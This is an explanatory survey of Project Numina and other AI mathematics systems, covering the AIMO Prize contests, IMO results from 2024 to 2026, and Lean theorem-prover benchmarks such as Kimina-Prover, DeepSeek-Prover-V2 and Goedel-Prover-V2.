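# Project Numina among AI mathematics systems: how open and closed efforts compare

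## Project Numina and the hidden-answer contests of the AIMO Prize

Project Numina is a non-profit organisation that builds open datasets, models and software for artificial intelligence in mathematics. Jia Li, Yann Fleureau, Guillaume Lample, Stan Polu and Hélène Evain founded it in late 2023 with initial support from the French company Mistral AI, according to Hugging Face's *How NuminaMath Won the 1st AIMO Progress Prize*. Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, contributed two engineers. The investment firm General Catalyst, the research company Answer.AI and a mathematics centre at Peking University also supported the project. Project Numina says it uses donations and prize money only for its own work.

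Numina became known for NuminaMath, a large public collection of competition problems with solutions, and for the small model trained on it that won a contest for open models in 2024. In 2025 it worked with the Kimi team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI to build Kimina-Prover, which writes computer-checked proofs. Two proving agents, Numina-Lean-Agent and Numina Fuse, followed in 2026. Over the same years Google DeepMind, OpenAI and others built mathematics systems that outsiders cannot download, so Numina's record is one way to judge how well open systems keep up with closed ones.

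### Answers, proofs and degrees of openness

Some mathematics contests require only a final answer, usually a number. Marking is instant and easy, but a wrong argument can still produce the right number. Others require a proof, which somebody has to read.

An informal proof is one in ordinary mathematical prose, the kind found in textbooks and olympiad scripts. A formal proof is one in a language that a computer can check. The most widely used such language in this field is Lean, a programming language and proof checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows by rule. A complete Lean proof can be two lines long:

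```lean
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by
  exact Nat.add_comm a b
```

The first line states that two natural numbers have the same sum in either order. The second proves it by citing a result from Lean's library. Lean rejects the file if the statement is changed to `a + b = a + a`.

Most mathematics exists only in prose, so researchers are interested in autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical text into a formal language such as Lean. Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement, which may not match what the prose meant. For instance, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and the rule a − b + b = a becomes false if the translator declares a and b to be natural numbers. A bad translation can also make a problem easier, and Lean will still accept the proof.

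A closed system's model weights (the trained parameters) are not public, even if outsiders can pay to use it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, though its maker may withhold the training data and code. A fully open model comes with weights, training data and training code. NVIDIA released all three for the system in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026). That system reached gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students with six proof problems worth 42 points in total.

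A model usually runs inside a scaffold, which is the prompts, tools and control code that decide what the model does next. A scaffold can be open while the model inside it is closed. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) describes one open scaffold running on both OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 and Moonshot's open Kimi K3. A score from an open scaffold on a closed model is evidence about the scaffold, but it is little evidence about open models until someone repeats the run with one.

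### The first contest and Numina's recipe

The trading firm XTX Markets launched the AIMO Prize, a $10 million fund, in November 2023 to encourage people to build a publicly shared model that can win IMO gold. Of this, $5 million is set aside for the first to do so in an approved competition. Smaller Progress Prizes reward steps toward that goal. The first Progress Prize ran from April to June 2024 on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, and 1,161 teams took part, according to PR Newswire's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina* (2024).

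Teams had to solve 50 hidden problems with integer answers. The problems were about as hard as those on the AMC 12 and AIME, two American contests below olympiad level. A submission could use only open-weight models released before 23 February 2024. It ran on Kaggle's machines for at most nine hours, or under eleven minutes per problem, using either one P100 or two T4 graphics chips, which were already old. The AIMO Prize's rules also required teams to publish their code, method, data and model parameters before they could collect any money. Most of the pool of about $1 million was reserved for a score of 47 or more on both of the contest's problem sets.

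Numina won with a score of 29 out of 50 and received $131,072. The contest barred closed models, so by itself this result only compares open entries with each other under tight compute limits.

According to Hugging Face, Numina started with DeepSeekMath-Base 7B, an open-weight model with seven billion parameters that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on extra mathematical text. Numina also tried larger models, but they ran slowly on Kaggle's chips, and the smaller model was hard to beat.

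The team then collected problems ranging from Chinese school exercises to international olympiad questions, mainly from PDFs of exam papers and from online forums. It extracted the text from the PDFs, split it into problem-solution pairs, translated these into English and rewrote each solution as a chain of thought, a step-by-step argument ending in a clearly formatted answer. General Catalyst's *Our Partnership with Project Numina* puts the finished collection at 860,000 pairs.

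Numina then fine-tuned the model in two stages, meaning that it trained an existing model further on chosen examples. In the first stage, the model learned from the written solutions. For the second, Numina picked about 60,000 problems with numerical answers and had OpenAI's GPT-4 write solutions that consisted of some reasoning, a short Python program, the program's output, and more reasoning. The team discarded every solution whose final answer did not match the known one and repeated the process three times. Training took ten hours on eight H100 chips.

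During the contest, the system made 48 copies of each problem. The model worked on each copy until it had written a complete block of Python. The system then ran the code and pasted the output back in, including any error messages, so the model could correct itself. This cycle could repeat up to four times. After dropping the broken attempts, the system submitted the most common answer.

One of the contest's sample problems shows how the vote works. The parabola y = kx² − 2kx + l meets the line y = 4 at two points that lie 6 apart, and the task is to find the sum of the squares of their distances from the origin. The parabola is symmetric about x = 1, so the points are (−2, 4) and (4, 4), and the sum is 20 + 32 = 52. Suppose that eight attempts go like this:

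- three reach 52;
- two forget the height of the line and get 4 + 16 = 20;
- one places each point 6 from the axis instead of 3 and gets 106;
- one squares the distance between the points and gets 36;
- one never produces working code and drops out.

The system submits 52, the correct answer, though only three of the seven surviving attempts reached it. The vote works because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. It fails when the model makes one particular mistake more often than it finds the right answer. If the model leaves out the height of the line in 40% of attempts and solves the problem correctly in 30%, more attempts make the vote more likely to select the wrong answer.

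With only the first stage of training and a vote over 32 attempts, Numina's best score on the public leaderboard was 8 out of 50. Training on another team's dataset, in which each solution used a single Python program, raised that to 16. On MATH, an older benchmark of competition problems, Numina's final model scored 68.2% and DeepSeek's own model of the same size scored 58.8%, both using Python. This comparison is probably the fairest measure of what Numina added. OpenAI's closed GPT-4o scored 76.6% on the same benchmark without running any code.

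Numina also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model produces attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. It saw no significant gain and dropped the method, which would be central to Kimina-Prover a year later.

General Catalyst reports that Numina released the weights, the dataset and the code for training and running the model under a permissive licence. But by the definitions above, only the part of the winning model that Numina built was fully open. DeepSeek had published the base model's weights but not its training text, and a closed model had generated the solutions for the second stage.

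### The second contest and the comparison with o3-preview

The second Progress Prize, decided in 2025, kept the format but raised the difficulty to national olympiad level. More than 2,200 teams entered. NVIDIA's *Math Test?* describes the winning entry, which solved 34 of 50 problems in five hours on four L4 chips and earned $262,144.

Like Numina, NVIDIA fine-tuned a modest open-weight base model (Qwen2.5-14B-Base, from Alibaba) on solutions written by stronger models, and its system used Python and chose answers by vote. But the stronger models were mainly DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, both open-weight, so NVIDIA did not need a closed model to write solutions, as GPT-4 had done for Numina. The team also worked hard to make the system faster. For example, the system might start twelve attempts at a problem and stop as soon as four agreed. Compressing the model's numbers to eight bits made it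 1.5 times faster, and drafting several words ahead made it another 1.8 times faster.

The scores of 29 in the first contest and 34 in the second are not directly comparable, because the second contest used harder problems and different hardware. Both the problems and the hardware changed again for the third contest, so its scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones either.

The second contest produced a direct comparison with a closed model. In 2025 the AIMO Prize and OpenAI tested o3-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model, on problems from the contest. It solved 43, 46 and 47 out of 50 at three increasing levels of compute. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) reports a higher score for the same evaluation, all 50 "with sufficient compute", and compares it with 34 for the best open entry on Kaggle. The lower scores are safer to use because each is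 tied to a named model and a stated level of compute.

On either account, the closed side was well ahead. Extra compute helped o3-preview solve four more problems, but even its lowest-compute run solved nine more than the best open entry. It is hard to say how much of that nine-problem gap came from a better model, because the Kaggle entries were limited to six minutes per problem on four modest chips, and OpenAI had no such limit. A fair test of openness would have given both sides the same hardware.

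Public and private scores from these contests are not directly comparable. During a contest, teams see their scores on Kaggle's public problem set and can keep adjusting their systems to it, but the final ranking comes from a separate private set. NVIDIA's 34 is a private score, and its model did worse on the public problems, so comparing the 34 with another team's public score makes NVIDIA look better than it should. More often, such comparisons favor the team with the public score, because that score is usually the best of many tries. In the third contest, Nitarach submitted one unchanged system 21 times and scored between 34 and 42, with a mean of 39.3, so quoting the best run would add almost three points through luck.

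### What the third contest added

The o3-preview comparison is now out of date. The third contest ended in 2026 and drew more than 4,000 teams, according to *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026). The problems went up to IMO level, and the answers were integers from 0 to 99,999. Entrants had five hours on a single H100, a far more powerful chip than those used in the earlier contests. Nitarach gives the top leaderboard score as 46 but doesn't say whether it comes from the private set. Nobody reached the 47 needed for the largest prize, according to *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify*, a 2026 talk by Nakago, a competitor from the Japanese company Sakana AI.

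Nitarach's own entry involved no training. It ran gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, eight times on each problem, with Python and a weighted vote. To test whether cleverer prompting would help, Nitarach told some of the eight attempts to try small cases first, and others to work backwards or to classify the problem before solving it. These mixed prompts scored between 38 and 40, which is indistinguishable from the plain system's 39.3. A prompt that made the model write code first scored 41, then 38 and 34 when repeated. Switching to the smaller gpt-oss-20b, with everything else the same, cut the mean to 31.0. Giving the small model 32 attempts instead of eight lowered the score further, to 26, because each attempt had less time.

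So the choice of base model was worth about eight points and the prompts about two at most, within the noise. That much holds up. Nitarach's explanation for it is weaker. If attempts tend to make the same mistakes, N of them are worth only

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent votes, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With N = 8 and ρ = 0.3, that is 2.6 votes. Varied prompts are supposed to lower ρ, and Nitarach argues that they cannot, because all 19 measured values of ρ were already negative. But the paper estimates ρ one problem at a time with

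ρ = [v(v − 1) / (N(N − 1)) − p²] / [p(1 − p)],

where v is the number of correct attempts and p = v/N. Substitute v/N for p and the expression reduces to −1/(N − 1), whatever the votes were. For eight attempts that is −0.143 and for sixteen −0.067, which are among the values the paper lists. The estimates reflect the number of attempts and carry no information about the model's errors. Why the prompts failed remains an open question.

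The vote caused a larger loss. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. The contest's hosts found that gpt-oss-120b reached about 45.5 of the 50 private problems at pass@20 and about 49 at pass@100. Nitarach's average run was about six points below the pass@20 figure, but this gap is approximate because the leaderboard scores may come from the other problem set. The model often produced the right answer in at least one attempt, but the vote selected a different one. Nakago's title refers to this difficulty, that a right answer is easier to produce than to recognise at this level. One remedy, which NVIDIA's team proposed after the second contest, is to have a model compare whole solutions and choose between them.

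Changes outside the model can matter a good deal when they include real checking. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* uses separate sessions for solving and reviewing, and the gap between Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 was much narrower with this scaffold than without it. Nitarach limits the negative result to prompts inside a fixed vote, which seems right.

Luck also had a large effect on the top rankings. Problems arrived one at a time in random order, so a system had to divide its time without information about later problems. Nakago describes a big reshuffle in the final ranking and argues that erratic systems had the best chance of a prize, since with enough of them competing, a few would score far above their average. The exact order of the leading teams is therefore weak evidence of how good their systems were.

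The third contest showed real progress by open systems. In 2025 no single open entry came near o3-preview. A year later an open-weight model on one chip averaged 39 on harder problems. But the weights came from OpenAI, whose best models are closed, and they were hard to improve. Nakago's team found that models of around 20 billion parameters were easy to improve with the public mathematics datasets, while models above 100 billion were very difficult. Numina had won in 2024 by building better data than anyone else in the contest. By 2026 it was harder to gain an advantage that way, at least for teams starting from the strongest open weights.

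All three contests marked only the final number. Štefánik and colleagues are organising a challenge to test what this marking misses. They turn olympiad problems into templates, for example by replacing the side lengths of a triangle with variables, and check whether a model that solved the original can also solve the variants. In their early tests, the variants could systematically mislead both open and closed models, including Qwen, GPT 5.2 and Gemini-Pro. A correct integer is therefore limited evidence of sound reasoning for either kind of model.

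The prize's organisers have since moved towards proofs. In June 2026 the AIMO Prize (2026) announced a contest of six IMO-style problems in which experts will grade written proofs. Entrants may build only on the OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus model families, whose makers publish training data and code as well as weights. That rules out gpt-oss-120b and the base models behind Numina's win in 2024 and NVIDIA's in 2025.

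## Olympiad papers graded by people, 2024 to 2026

At the IMO, contestants write proofs that human markers grade. Each of the two sessions lasts 4.5 hours and has three problems, and a complete proof earns seven points. A correct answer with a gap in the argument loses marks, so the contest tests reasoning, which the first three AIMO contests did not mark. In 2024 Google DeepMind finished one point short of gold. By 2026 a closed system had earned full marks, and NVIDIA's open entry had scored one point above the gold cutoff.

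### 2024: AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2

Google DeepMind used two closed systems on the 2024 problems, AlphaGeometry 2 for geometry and AlphaProof for everything else. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean and treats each proof as a single-player game. The position is the list of statements that still need a proof. A move is a tactic, an instruction that simplifies a statement, splits it into parts or proves it. The player wins when no statements remain.

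AlphaProof found a two-step proof for a 2020 IMO problem. The task is to show that (a + 2b + 3c + 4d)aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ < 1 when a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 and the four numbers add up to 1. The first step uses a library theorem about weighted averages to get aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ ≤ a² + b² + c² + d², which removes the variable exponents. The second step calls an automatic tool for polynomial inequalities and supplies it with a few useful expressions.

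Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, describe how AlphaProof learned to find such moves. After general pre-training, its three-billion-parameter network was trained on 300,000 examples of positions and moves from Mathlib, Lean's main library. That was too little, so Google DeepMind fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate about a million prose problems into Lean. This produced 80 million formal statements, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Translation errors do less harm here than in a contest, because the system can still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated statement.

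AlphaProof then trained on these statements by reinforcement learning. At each position, the network suggests several moves and estimates how promising the position is. A tree search modelled on AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, uses these estimates to look several moves ahead. The supplement by Hubert and colleagues shows that half of the attempts were to disprove the statement, and that the amount of search allowed for a problem grew by 17% after each failure, up to a cap. When Lean accepted a proof, training made the network more likely to choose the moves in it.

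For the hardest contest problems, AlphaProof trained further while working on each one. It generated many variants of the problem, tried to prove them, and learned from the successful proofs until it could solve the original. This is effective but slow, because the system has to train again for each problem.

AlphaGeometry 2, by contrast, takes problems in its own small language, in which "cyclic a b c d" means that four points lie on one circle. A symbolic engine applies fixed rules of geometry to the given facts until they yield nothing new. If the goal is not among the results, a language model suggests an extra point and the engine runs again. An extra point helps in school geometry too. To prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, one can add the midpoint of the third side. Joining it to the opposite corner splits the triangle into two smaller ones with matching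 sides, so the two angles are equal.

The main difficulty is choosing which points to add to the diagram. To train a language model to do this, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, generated about 300 million theorems from random diagrams, using no human problems. A deduction engine derived all the facts it could about each diagram, and a program then worked backwards from each fact to find the points that its proof needed but its statement did not mention. When solving a problem, the system runs several searches at once, and each can use facts that the others have proved. On 50 formal problems covering 25 years of IMO geometry, the engine alone solved 16 and the full system solved 42, while the average gold medallist would solve 40.9.

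AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 out of 42 at IMO 2024, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). The gold-medal threshold was 29. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired that year's problem selection committee, marked the solutions by the IMO's rules. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five human contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds. Neither system solved either of the two combinatorics problems. AlphaProof was generally weak at combinatorics. On a set of past IMO problems, with 500 chip-days per problem, it solved 73% of the algebra problems but only 20% of the combinatorics problems.

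The score was at silver level, but the conditions were much easier than a contestant's. People first translated the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days.

### 2025: gold level in prose

A year later, Google's model needed neither the translation nor the extra days. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that it read the official problems and wrote prose proofs within the 4.5-hour sessions. It solved five of the six problems perfectly and scored 35 points, exactly the gold threshold. The model explored several solutions in parallel and combined them. Google had trained it further on proof data and gave it a collection of good solutions and some general hints about IMO problems.

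OpenAI announced the same score as Google on the same five problems. Its experimental model also wrote in prose and worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). Both models were closed and unreleased at the time.

IMO coordinators marked Google's proofs by the criteria they use for students. OpenAI had not officially entered, and its researcher Alexander Wei said that three former IMO medallists had independently graded each proof (Himalaya Times, 2025). Official marking is better evidence because the company plays no part in choosing the markers. But OpenAI published its proofs, so any mathematician could look for mistakes.

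Luong and Lockhart note that the IMO's official review confirmed the answers but did not cover the system, its processes or the underlying model. Outsiders therefore rely on each company's word for what computing it used and whether people helped.

The companies also disagreed about timing. The IMO had asked the firms working with it to publish on 28 July, according to The Express Tribune. OpenAI announced its result on 19 July, and Google followed on 21 July with the IMO's permission. Willison quotes both sides in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said his company had held back to respect the board's request and let the students have their acclaim. Noam Brown of OpenAI said a board member had asked it to wait only until after the award ceremony, which it did. Brown added that OpenAI had declined the IMO's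 invitation to a Lean version of the contest and that the IMO had never offered it a prose option.

Formal systems also attempted the 2025 problems. Harmonic's Aristotle, which writes proofs in Lean, solved the same five problems as Google's and OpenAI's systems. ByteDance reported that its Lean system, Seed-Prover, scored 30 points, enough for silver, after three days. The move to prose meant that nobody had to translate the questions, but it did not by itself let systems solve more problems.

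Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the gold scores revealed little about new abilities. It uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, who rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and the sixth 50, which he calls "brutal". Only one other IMO since 2000 had so many problems rated 25 or below. Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The 2025 IMO had no problems rated between 25 and 50, so its results could not show whether the prose models had caught up with AlphaProof.

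This argument is convincing about difficulty. Epoch AI also credits the models with reliability, since each had one submission per problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap. But the ratings don't reflect that the result also showed general-purpose language models could work under a contestant's conditions, which AlphaProof had not done.

### Open models on the 2025 problems

Open systems reached the same level mainly through a loop in which a model writes a proof, checks it and repairs the faults. Huang and Yang had used such a loop in 2025 to get gold-level results from publicly available models, including the closed Gemini 2.5 Pro. The loop is built around the model, so others could reuse it with open-weight models.

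The Chinese company DeepSeek went further and trained models specifically to check proofs. For DeepSeekMath-V2, it trained a generator to write proofs, a verifier to find faults in them and a meta-verifier to check whether those faults were real. Without the meta-verifier, the verifier can report faults that a proof doesn't have. DeepSeek released the weights in November 2025 and reported that the model had solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems.

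Other teams then used DeepSeek's models to train smaller ones. Li, Zhan and colleagues built SU-01, described in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026), which has 30 billion parameters, about three billion of them active at a time. They first fine-tuned it on 338,000 solutions, checks and repairs, with an open-weight DeepSeek model as the main teacher. They then used reinforcement learning, first rewarding correct final answers and later whole proofs that DeepSeekMath-V2 judged complete and rigorous. When the model failed most of its attempts at a problem, the team gave it some of the failed proofs to repair.

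On the IMO 2025 problems, SU-01 reached only bronze level when it wrote each proof directly. It scored 35 with repeated checking and repair, so much of its gold-level performance came from extra computing while solving. The 2025 problems had also been public for about ten months. Li and colleagues removed known test problems from their training prompts, but they could not fully control what the starting model and the teacher had already been trained on. SU-01's score of 35 on the 2026 US olympiad, ten points above the gold line, is stronger evidence because those problems were newer.

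### IMO 2026

The 2026 contest in Shanghai provided a new set of problems. The gold medal cutoff was 29 points, and seven of the 666 contestants got full marks. Companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit their solutions within a set time.

Two Chinese companies announced perfect scores, according to The Standard. Xiaohongshu, known in English as RedNote, said its dots-note-3.0 had worked without human intervention and that the IMO's organisers had graded its solutions. Huawei announced full marks for its system Celia, but The Standard mentions official grading only for Xiaohongshu.

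Chen reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026) that Xiaohongshu planned to release its model soon. On 14 August, its dots studio published the weights of *dots3-note Preview*, a 280-billion-parameter model. But the winning entry, which scored 42 points, cannot be downloaded outside the company. It used a different branch of the model inside an internal scaffold that generated proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them. DataNorth AI's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026) therefore warns against attributing the score to the public version.

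NVIDIA's entry scored lower, but outsiders can inspect far more of it. According to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, official graders awarded it 30 points, with full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. The entry used three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model with 550 billion parameters: the standard release, one fine-tuned further on proofs and one given further reinforcement learning.

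For each problem, the three versions wrote 384 proofs between them, using eight prompts that suggested different strategies. The two specialist versions each judged every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if it was judged complete and correct all 16 times. If none passed, the system took up to 16 of the best attempts, attached the criticisms and asked for 192 revisions, repeating this for up to eight rounds. At the end, all three versions marked the surviving proofs out of seven, 16 times each, and the system submitted the proof with the highest average.

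The four proofs that earned full marks were ready within 76 minutes. The other two were ready within 100 minutes and earned one point each, raising the score from 28 to 30, past the gold-medal cutoff. The search made no further progress before the deadline. The whole run used about 4,800 hours of processor time on NVIDIA's GB200 chips, far more computing than the third AIMO contest allowed with its single-chip limit. NVIDIA's recipe is open, but few groups could afford to repeat the run.

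The run also showed that models can be unreliable graders. The system's own checks implied a score of about 32, and a separate panel of models produced a similar score. Both gave credit to proofs of Problems 3 and 6 that the official graders considered nearly worthless. Using sixteen or more judgments did not remove the error, because the models missed the same flaws. After more than eight hours of search, the system found a better proof of Problem 6, which came too late to count but received four points out of seven from independent mathematicians.

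The entries with known human graders compare as follows.

| System | Points | Time | Form of the problems | Graders | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | 28 | Up to three days | Formal, translated by people | Gowers and Myers | Closed |
| Gemini Deep Think, 2025 | 35 | 4.5 hours per session | Prose | IMO coordinators | Closed |
| OpenAI's experimental model, 2025 | 35 | 4.5 hours per session | Prose | Three former medallists | Closed |
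| NVIDIA's Nemotron system, 2026 | 30 | 4.5 hours per session | Prose | IMO graders | Public, with data and code |
| Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0, 2026 | 42 | Set limit | Not reported | IMO graders | Contest version closed |

Scores from different years are hard to compare because the difficulty varies. A score of 30 won gold in 2026 but would have been five points short of gold in 2025. In 2026, though, the best officially graded closed system scored 12 points more than NVIDIA's system.

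Unofficial tests suggest a much smaller gap. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the 2026 problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Axiom Math, and to Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3. Das said all four scored a perfect 42. The Standard does not report who marked the proofs, so the GPT and Claude scores are weaker evidence than Xiaohongshu's.

Cline, which makes an AI coding tool, tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5, Kimi K3 and two DeepSeek models. Its *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* reports a gold-level result at very low cost. But GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 marked the proofs. They were not told which model had written each one, which reduces favouritism but does not prevent errors that models share. NVIDIA's experience with Problems 3 and 6 is a good reason to treat such marks as provisional.

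The best unofficial evidence for Kimi K3 comes from *Humanize Olympiad Agents*, because it relied on Lean rather than a model's judgment. A separate session reviewed each proof, and a checking program had to confirm that the theorem matched a trusted formal statement and that the proof used only permitted axioms. With this scaffold, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved all six problems.

Axiom Math supplied the formal statements, so this test resembles AlphaProof's in 2024 more than the official contest in 2026. In 2024, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of six problems from formal statements. Two years later, Kimi K3, an open-weight model, solved all six on a different paper. This is strong evidence that open-weight models can support olympiad-level proving, but it does not show how IMO markers would score Kimi K3's proofs in prose.

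There appears to be no record of Project Numina entering any of these olympiads. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* cites Numina-Lean-Agent only as related work. Kimi K3 comes from Numina's former partner Moonshot, but it is a different model from Kimina-Prover. Numina's own provers write in Lean, and most of the evidence about them comes from computer-marked tests.

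## Lean benchmarks: Kimina-Prover, DeepSeek-Prover and Goedel-Prover

Most published scores for Lean provers come from two benchmarks, miniF2F and PutnamBench. The test half of miniF2F has 244 problems from school contests, ranging from American multiple-choice papers to the IMO. The Lean version of PutnamBench now has 672 problems from the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. In both benchmarks, the system receives a theorem already written in Lean and has to supply a proof that Lean accepts. Checking a proof takes little compute, so a system can make thousands of attempts at each problem.

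### Counting attempts

Scores on these tests usually take the form pass@k, the share of problems a prover solves at least once in k attempts. If a prover has a 10% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, its chance of proving it within 32 attempts is 1 − 0.9³², or about 97%. If its chance per attempt is only 0.1%, it has about a 3% chance within 32 attempts but is almost certain to succeed within 8,192. A prover that scores 80% at pass@8192 can therefore be weaker than one that scores 70% at pass@32, so scores at different k don't belong in one ranking.

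Unlike the votes in the AIMO contests, Lean reliably picks out a correct attempt, so one success among thousands of failures is enough.

### How Kimina-Prover learned to write proofs

Numina and Moonshot's Kimi team described their first prover in *Kimina-Prover Preview* (2025). They started from Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 72 billion parameters.

Training required many theorems stated in Lean, but most problem collections, including NuminaMath, were in prose. The team trained a smaller model, Kimina-Autoformalizer-7B, to translate these problems into Lean. Lean could not check whether a translation matched the prose, so the team used a language model to do so.

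The team then wanted the prover to reason in a mixture of prose and Lean. To show that n² + n is even, for example, it might note that one of two neighbouring numbers must be even, write the Lean line `have h : Even (n * (n + 1)) := Nat.even_mul_succ_self n`, and continue in prose. It builds the final proof mostly from these Lean fragments. To teach the format, the team gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet olympiad-style problems with both a prose solution and a Lean proof, and had it write the reasoning that connects them. This produced about 20,000 starter examples. The team tried several other models but found only Claude's work satisfactory, so Numina again relied on a closed model for training data, as it had with GPT-4 in 2024. The team also added prose reasoning from Kimi k1.5, because Claude's examples showed too few ways of going back over a mistake.

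The team then trained the model with reinforcement learning. In each round, the model attempted 1,000 problems eight times each, and each attempt received a reward of 1 if Lean accepted the proof and 0 if it didn't. Training compares an attempt's reward with the average for its problem. If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so training pushes the model towards each success with a weight of 0.75 and away from each failure with a weight of 0.25. A penalty keeps the model from changing too much at once. The pushes away from failures tended to break the mixed format, so the team discarded half of them at random. It also kept only attempts whose reasoning contained at least 60% of the Lean code in the final proof. During training, the average output grew from about 2,500 tokens (word fragments) to more than 10,000, and pass@32 on miniF2F rose from 61.8% to almost 69%.

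Each round required 8,000 checks. Numina built a server, now known as the Kimina Lean Server, that keeps Lean's libraries loaded between proofs and runs many copies of Lean in parallel. It performs up to 100 checks per second on a 64-core machine, so a round can take as little as 80 seconds. Other researchers have since adopted it, including Kim, Han and Hwang in *Benchmarking Testing in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026).

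On miniF2F, Kimina-Prover's 72B model scored 52.9% at pass@1, 68.9% at pass@32 and 80.7% at pass@8192. The best earlier result was 72.95%, from BFS-Prover, a smaller model that searches for a proof step by step. Extra attempts soon helped Kimina-Prover less, and a 256-fold increase from 32 to 8,192 added 29 problems. If it had a 53% chance of proving each problem on every attempt, it would prove nearly all of them within eight attempts. It reached only 65.2% at pass@8 because it could prove some problems almost every time and others almost never.

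Closed general-purpose models did much worse at the time. At pass@32, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 24.6% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.7%. Both could answer all 15 of miniF2F's AIME problems in prose, but o3-mini proved only one in Lean and Gemini two. Lean seems to have been harder for them than the mathematics.

In April 2025 the team released only two smaller models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, trained on the large model's output. The 7B version scored 63.1% at pass@32. Outsiders could not download the large model, which had scored the headline 80.7%. Numina's Hugging Face collection, AI-MO's *Kimina Prover*, lists a full 72B model and new 8B and 1.7B versions dated 10 July 2025, and three more small models dated 14 August. The new 72B model was much stronger, scoring 84.0% at pass@32 and 87.7% at pass@1024, according to *Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025). The paper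 also lists 92.2% for a version with further reinforcement learning at test time, but gives its budget as unknown.

### DeepSeek's subgoals and Goedel's graded problems

DeepSeek released its own prover in the same month as the Kimina preview. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, describe a method that splits a theorem into subgoals. DeepSeek-V3, a general open-weight model, first plans the proof in prose and then writes the plan as a Lean outline with gaps. A simple outline might look like this:

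```lean
theorem two_mul_le (a b : ℝ) : 2 * a * b ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 := by
  have h1 : 0 ≤ (a - b) ^ 2 := by sorry
  have h2 : (a - b) ^ 2 = a ^ 2 - 2 * a * b + b ^ 2 := by sorry
  linarith
```

The word `sorry` marks a gap, which Lean accepts in a draft but not in a finished proof. The last line derives the theorem from h1 and h2. A 7B prover works on each gap separately and may use earlier subgoals to prove later ones. Here it would prove h1 from the fact that squares are never negative, and h2 by multiplying out the bracket.

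DeepSeek then looked for hard theorems that the small prover could not prove as a whole, but whose subgoals it had all proved. It combined those proofs with DeepSeek-V3's reasoning to make hundreds of initial training examples, so it needed no closed model for this step. Next it used reinforcement learning, with the same reward of 1 or 0 and, early on, a penalty for dropping the planned subgoals from the proof. The method produced models with 7 and 671 billion parameters.

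Goedel-Prover-V2, from a team led by Princeton University, is much smaller, with versions of 8 and 32 billion parameters. Lin and colleagues first trained it on proofs written by DeepSeek's provers, then generated problems suited to its current ability. When the model failed to prove a theorem, they extracted the unfinished subgoals from its attempt and used them as new, easier problems. A general-purpose model wrote simpler versions of unsolved problems and harder versions of solved ones. Some of the generated statements were false, so the team also added their negations to the training set.

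The team also trained the model to revise rejected proofs using Lean's error messages, up to twice per attempt. This raised the 32B model's pass@32 on miniF2F from 88.1% to 90.4%, but each attempt can then contain three full proofs, so 32 attempts can produce 96. Late in training, pass@1 kept improving while pass@32 fell, because the attempts had become too similar. The team countered this by averaging the trained model's parameters with those of the model it had started from.

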